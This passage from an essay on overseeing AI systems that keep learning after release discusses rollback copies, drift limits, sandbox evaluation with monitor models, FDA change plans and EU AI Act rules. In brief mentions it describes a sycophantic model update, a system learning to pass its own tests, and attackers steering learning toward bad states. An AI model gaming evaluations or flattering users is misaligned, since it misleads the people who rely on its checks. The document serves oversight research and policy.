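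As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge also advised keeping several technical options open and, where nobody knows what a correction would cost, choosing options with low fixed costs. He studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These are hard to correct because they take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. Smaller units are easier to correct but lose economies of scale. If the company trained a separate model for each examination board, it could correct one without changing the others, but it would pay more for training and testing.

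Croy objects that developers cannot tell early on how much correctability is worth paying for. In 1908, for instance, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The study assistant presents the same difficulty. Suppose that regular tests and stored copies cost £20,000 a year, that a bad update does £5,000 of damage a week, and that these precautions cut the repair time from ten weeks to one. They save £45,000 per bad update, so they pay for themselves if bad updates happen more often than about once every 27 months. At the concept stage, the company knows neither how often bad updates will happen nor how much damage they will do. Croy concludes that Collingridge's advice depends on the predictions Collingridge had given up on. Croy recommends only that developers include some easily corrected options among those they pursue.

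The objection is weaker where correction is very easy. For software, part of correction is easy, namely keeping old versions to go back to, but noticing that something has gone wrong is much harder. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so a year of weekly copies fits on one ordinary hard disk.

### Precautions for a learning system

A stored copy should include the system's memory, instructions and update rule as well as its weights. If engineers restored only the weights, a harmful note or a badly designed reward could cause the same fault again. The copy must also date from before the fault. OpenAI had a sound version of GPT-4o to restore, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the goblins to their source.

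Keeping what the system learns about each student in a separate file makes that knowledge easy to inspect and delete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar separation inside the model, with stable parts that hold safety behaviour and other parts that learn from use. This is much harder, because in current models the same weights can affect both whether the model refuses a request and how well it writes code.

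The Initiative also proposes that a system stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and be evaluated again if it drifts further. The company could ask the assistant the same 1,000 questions every month and stop updates if the share of full solutions rose more than 5 percentage points above the tested version's. If it compared each version only with the previous one, twelve monthly rises of 2 points would all pass, even though they add up to 24 points. The company should also switch learning off during these tests, because a system that learns from them may just get better at passing them.

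Somebody must have the authority to stop or reverse an update. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able to detect or prevent it. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be liable, but the firms could at least specify in their contracts who monitors the model and who may restore an older version. For the study assistant, the planning document could name an engineer on call and tell teachers how to reach that person on weekends.

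### What each way of updating costs

Designers also have to choose how the system will normally adapt. *Evolvability of Machine Learning-based Systems*, by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and Raibulet, proposes that designers first list changes that could affect the system. They label each change as data drift or concept drift and rate its severity, speed, duration and likelihood of recurring as low, medium or high. They then compare five ways of updating the system.

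| Method | Changes it suits | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning: one model learns continuously from new examples | Gradual, mild changes | It adapts slowly to abrupt changes and may forget old skills; the operator finds it harder to add or remove copies as demand varies |
| Sliding window: engineers regularly retrain from scratch on recent data | Severe, fast changes | Retraining takes time and computing, and stored data can threaten privacy |
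| Rebuilding after a detector reports drift | Severe, abrupt changes | A false alarm can remove a good model from service |
| Keeping a library of past models and reusing one that fits | Changes that recur | Storage, as well as the risk of false alarms |
| Combining several models and giving more weight to those that have recently done well | A mixture of gradual, abrupt and recurring changes | Answers take longer and are harder to explain |

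For the study assistant, a library might suit the exam season, when students ask for revision help in much the same way every spring. A sliding window would suit a new syllabus better, because answers that fitted the old one would soon drop out of the training data.

The method that best fits the expected changes may still be the wrong choice. Leest and colleagues describe a service that predicts which customers are about to cancel so that it can offer them discounts. One method fits the expected changes well and two others fit partly. The designers might still choose one of the partial fits, the sliding window, because they need to add and remove copies easily.

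Researchers have studied methods for updating models for more than two decades. The framework for choosing between them is newer, and Leest and colleagues demonstrated it only on this illustrative case. It relies on experts being able to predict how drift will unfold, which Collingridge doubted. The methods also adapt to whatever signal the designers provide. If students' ratings reward full solutions, a system that adapts faster will start giving them out sooner.

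### Evaluating a trajectory

Tests of the released version go out of date as a system learns, and repeating them all after every update is impractical if the system updates often and learns separately from each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating trajectories, both to find out which behaviours a system could develop and to forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

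Evaluators would pursue both goals in a sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of the system learn over many sessions. They could write the inputs, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At intervals they would switch learning off, test what the system can do and what it tends to do, and then switch learning back on. The results would show which behaviours ordinary use leads to, how often they occur, and how much effort an attacker would need to produce a dangerous one.

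The same records would provide training data for a monitor, a second model that forecasts how behaviour will change. Each example would contain the system's state, the interactions that followed and the behaviour evaluators then measured. After release, the monitor might forecast a 30% chance that a copy of the study assistant will be giving mostly full solutions within a month. It should also report the uncertainty of its forecasts and flag when a copy is becoming less predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a related model by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within one conversation.

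Some experiments with learning agents work like small sandboxes. They also show how long a sandbox may have to run. An evaluator who had stopped the customer service simulation by Shao and colleagues after 50 rounds would have approved the agent.

### Obstacles to forecasting

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could defeat their proposal. One is chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. Suppose the difference between a forecast and the assistant's real behaviour doubles every week. If evaluators can measure the share of full solutions to within 0.1 percentage points and will accept an error of 10, their forecast is useful for

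$$\log_2\left(\frac{10}{0.1}\right) \approx 6.6 \text{ weeks}$$

Measuring ten times more precisely would extend this to only about 10 weeks. A single pair of diverging copies can reveal chaos, but we can't rule it out everywhere, however many copies we test without seeing divergence.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states it moves towards when it starts nearby. Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation has two, full skill and no skill, and a sandbox that simulated only students heading for the first would miss the second. Even if 300 varied simulated students all did well, up to about 1% of similar students could still do badly. Attackers make both obstacles worse because they can search for the rare inputs that lead to a bad state.

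Developers could avoid these problems by choosing update rules that bring different copies of a system closer together at each step, as in the earlier example where the gap between two assistants halved every month. They could also stop a system from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or have a monitor pause or reverse learning when the forecasts become uncertain. Other choices involve a trade-off. A system that seeks novelty explores more states but becomes more sensitive to small differences, while one that avoids surprises is more stable but may get stuck in a bad state.

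### Objections to trajectory evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer five alternative views. Sceptics might say that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They reply that only experiments can settle this, which justifies running the experiments but gives no reason to expect success. Others might argue that developers already cannot test everything before release, because users build new agents around existing models. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this is a problem and see trajectory evaluation as part of the solution, since these agents also learn.

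Filtering a system's outputs does not replace planning for later change. Filters are useful for blocking plainly harmful text, but they can miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. For example, a filter might block a request for malware but find nothing obvious to block in a long series of slightly too helpful homework answers.

Existing tests are not enough to plan for how a general-purpose assistant may change after release. Developers retrain and attack their models before release to see what they might become, but these tests don't cover what a particular copy later experiences. Evaluators of older learning systems test after every step, but those systems learn a few well-defined tasks, whereas a general-purpose assistant may learn something different from each user.

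These answers give good reason to try trajectory evaluation, but they do not show that it would work. Nobody has yet built the full combination of sandbox and monitor, and Pacchiardi and colleagues do not settle how to make developers use it.

### Change control plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have gone further in putting plans for later change into practice. A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a significant change can require a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews some future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

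- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their likely effects

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of cancer in breast X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software each year on images from new scanners. The company itself would test each version on images kept out of training, and release it only if it missed no more cancers than the version the FDA had reviewed. It would not need a new application each time. Extending the software to look for heart disease as well would fall outside the plan. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

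An early device with such a plan is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. There is little public evidence yet on how well the plans have worked. Researchers could gather some by comparing how often makers had to withdraw updates made under plans with how often they had to withdraw updates that went through separate applications.

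The approach suits devices whose answers someone can later check, such as whether a patient had cancer. A plan for the study assistant would be harder to write. The company could promise to test each version on mathematics problems, but it would also need a way to measure whether students were becoming less willing to start a problem alone.

### Learning after release in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also allows some changes that a maker has planned in advance. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants and AI in many medical devices. The study assistant would probably count as high-risk if schools used it to assess students and steer their learning, but probably not if it only gave hints.

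Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. However, if a system continues to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that a system whose intended purpose changes counts as a new system.

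Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse information on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, which gives European standards bodies time to explain how providers can comply. The amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It leaves Article 15 and the exception for planned learning unchanged,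 and gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The Commission may also limit some requirements, including those of Article 15, for products that other EU laws already regulate at least as strictly.

How much the exception covers will depend on how precisely a provider has to describe a change in advance. The law refers to changes in the system's performance as well as in the system itself, which suggests that a provider should state what range of performance to expect. The provider of a tutoring system might promise, for example, that full solutions will remain between 5% and 15% of its answers. If it were enough to write that the system will adapt to users' ratings, the exception would cover almost anything the system learned.

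Learning after release also weakens rules based on how much computing went into a model's training. Wilf-Townsend points out that both the AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, use training compute to identify models that need more oversight. If a model can gain abilities through use, its training compute becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do.

### When drift becomes significant

A plan helps only if someone can recognise a change that falls outside it. In 25 interviews with developers, assessors and researchers in 2022, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (*AI Impermanence*, 2025) found that AI systems change by accident, through updates or by design, and that assessors have trouble telling wanted changes from unwanted ones. Continuous assessment would help, but assessors can do it only to a limited extent. Changes can also be sudden. When shopping habits changed in March 2020, a system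 that suggested replacements for out-of-stock items at the grocery delivery service Instacart fell from 93% to 61% accuracy.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency brought together experts to consider when drift in medical AI becomes significant. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports their consensus recommendation to look at how fast and in which direction performance is changing, how large the change is, what caused it and what harm it could do.

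The speed at which a system's behaviour changes determines how long people have to react. Suppose a tool for emergency departments normally misses 2% of urgent cases, and the hospital sets a warning threshold at 3% and an action threshold at 4%. If the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, staff have ten months between the warning and the point at which they must act. If it suddenly jumps to 5%, they have no time between the two. Delays in learning how patients fared also reduce the time available. If the hospital finds out only six months later which cases were urgent, then under the gradual rise the tool will already miss 4.6% when staff discover that it has reached 4%.

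Size is harder to define, because no single measure suits every device. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest assessors could count the patients who would receive different treatment. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk of heart disease is above 10%. If its patients become older on average, the share above that threshold might rise from 20% to 30%. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 more would then receive treatment, even if the model were as accurate as before.

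The cause of a change in performance may lie outside the model. In a breast-screening study by de Vries and colleagues, a software update to the X-ray equipment changed the images slightly, and an unchanged AI system recalled three times as many women for further tests. The remedy was to adjust the system's decision threshold for the new software. Causes can also be mixed. A sepsis warning may lead doctors to treat a patient early, and if the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning may look like a false alarm in the records. Rotalinti and colleagues say that working out how much each cause contributes remains an open problem.

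How large a change the hospital can accept depends on the harm it could cause. A rise in false alarms may be tolerable in screening, while even a small rise in missed cases could be dangerous in an emergency department. A change with little medical effect can still matter legally if it disadvantages one group of patients.

The framework sets no numerical thresholds, so makers and regulators must choose them for each device. It reflects the judgement of a group of experts and draws on real cases, but nobody has yet tested whether hospitals that use it detect harmful drift sooner.

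### What each measure assumes

All these measures require some foresight, but the amount varies considerably.

| Measure | What it can catch | What people must foresee | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | Faults in the system that people notice while they still have a sound copy | That they may need a copy | OpenAI used it successfully with GPT-4o |
| Limits on drift | Gradual changes in the behaviour they measure | Which behaviour to measure | A proposal |
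| Choosing an update method to suit the expected drift | Changes in inputs or correct answers | How the world is likely to change | Long research on the methods, but none on whether the framework improves the choice |
| Sandboxes and monitors | Faults that develop over many simulated sessions | How users will behave | Small experiments only |
| FDA change control plans | Updates that fail the agreed tests | Which changes to make and how to test them | In use, with little public evidence of results |
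| EU rules | Feedback loops and changes outside the documented range | What range of change is acceptable | Law, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet |
| The UK expert group's framework | Drift that crosses a threshold | What harm would look like and how to measure it | Expert consensus |

Restoring an earlier version requires the least foresight. A plan based on OpenAI's existing tests would have let the sycophantic update to GPT-4o through, but OpenAI could still reverse the update. However, restoring an earlier version helps only after some harm has happened, and it repairs only the system. Students who let the assistant do their homework for a year would still have missed that practice.

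Before the full release, the company could test how quickly it can reverse a mistake. If its three trial schools agreed, it could secretly give some classes a version that offers full solutions too readily, then record how long teachers take to report the problem and how long engineers take to restore the old version. These measurements would replace two of the guesses in the earlier cost calculation. The times would probably be shorter than for an unforeseen fault, because the company would be testing one it had already thought of.
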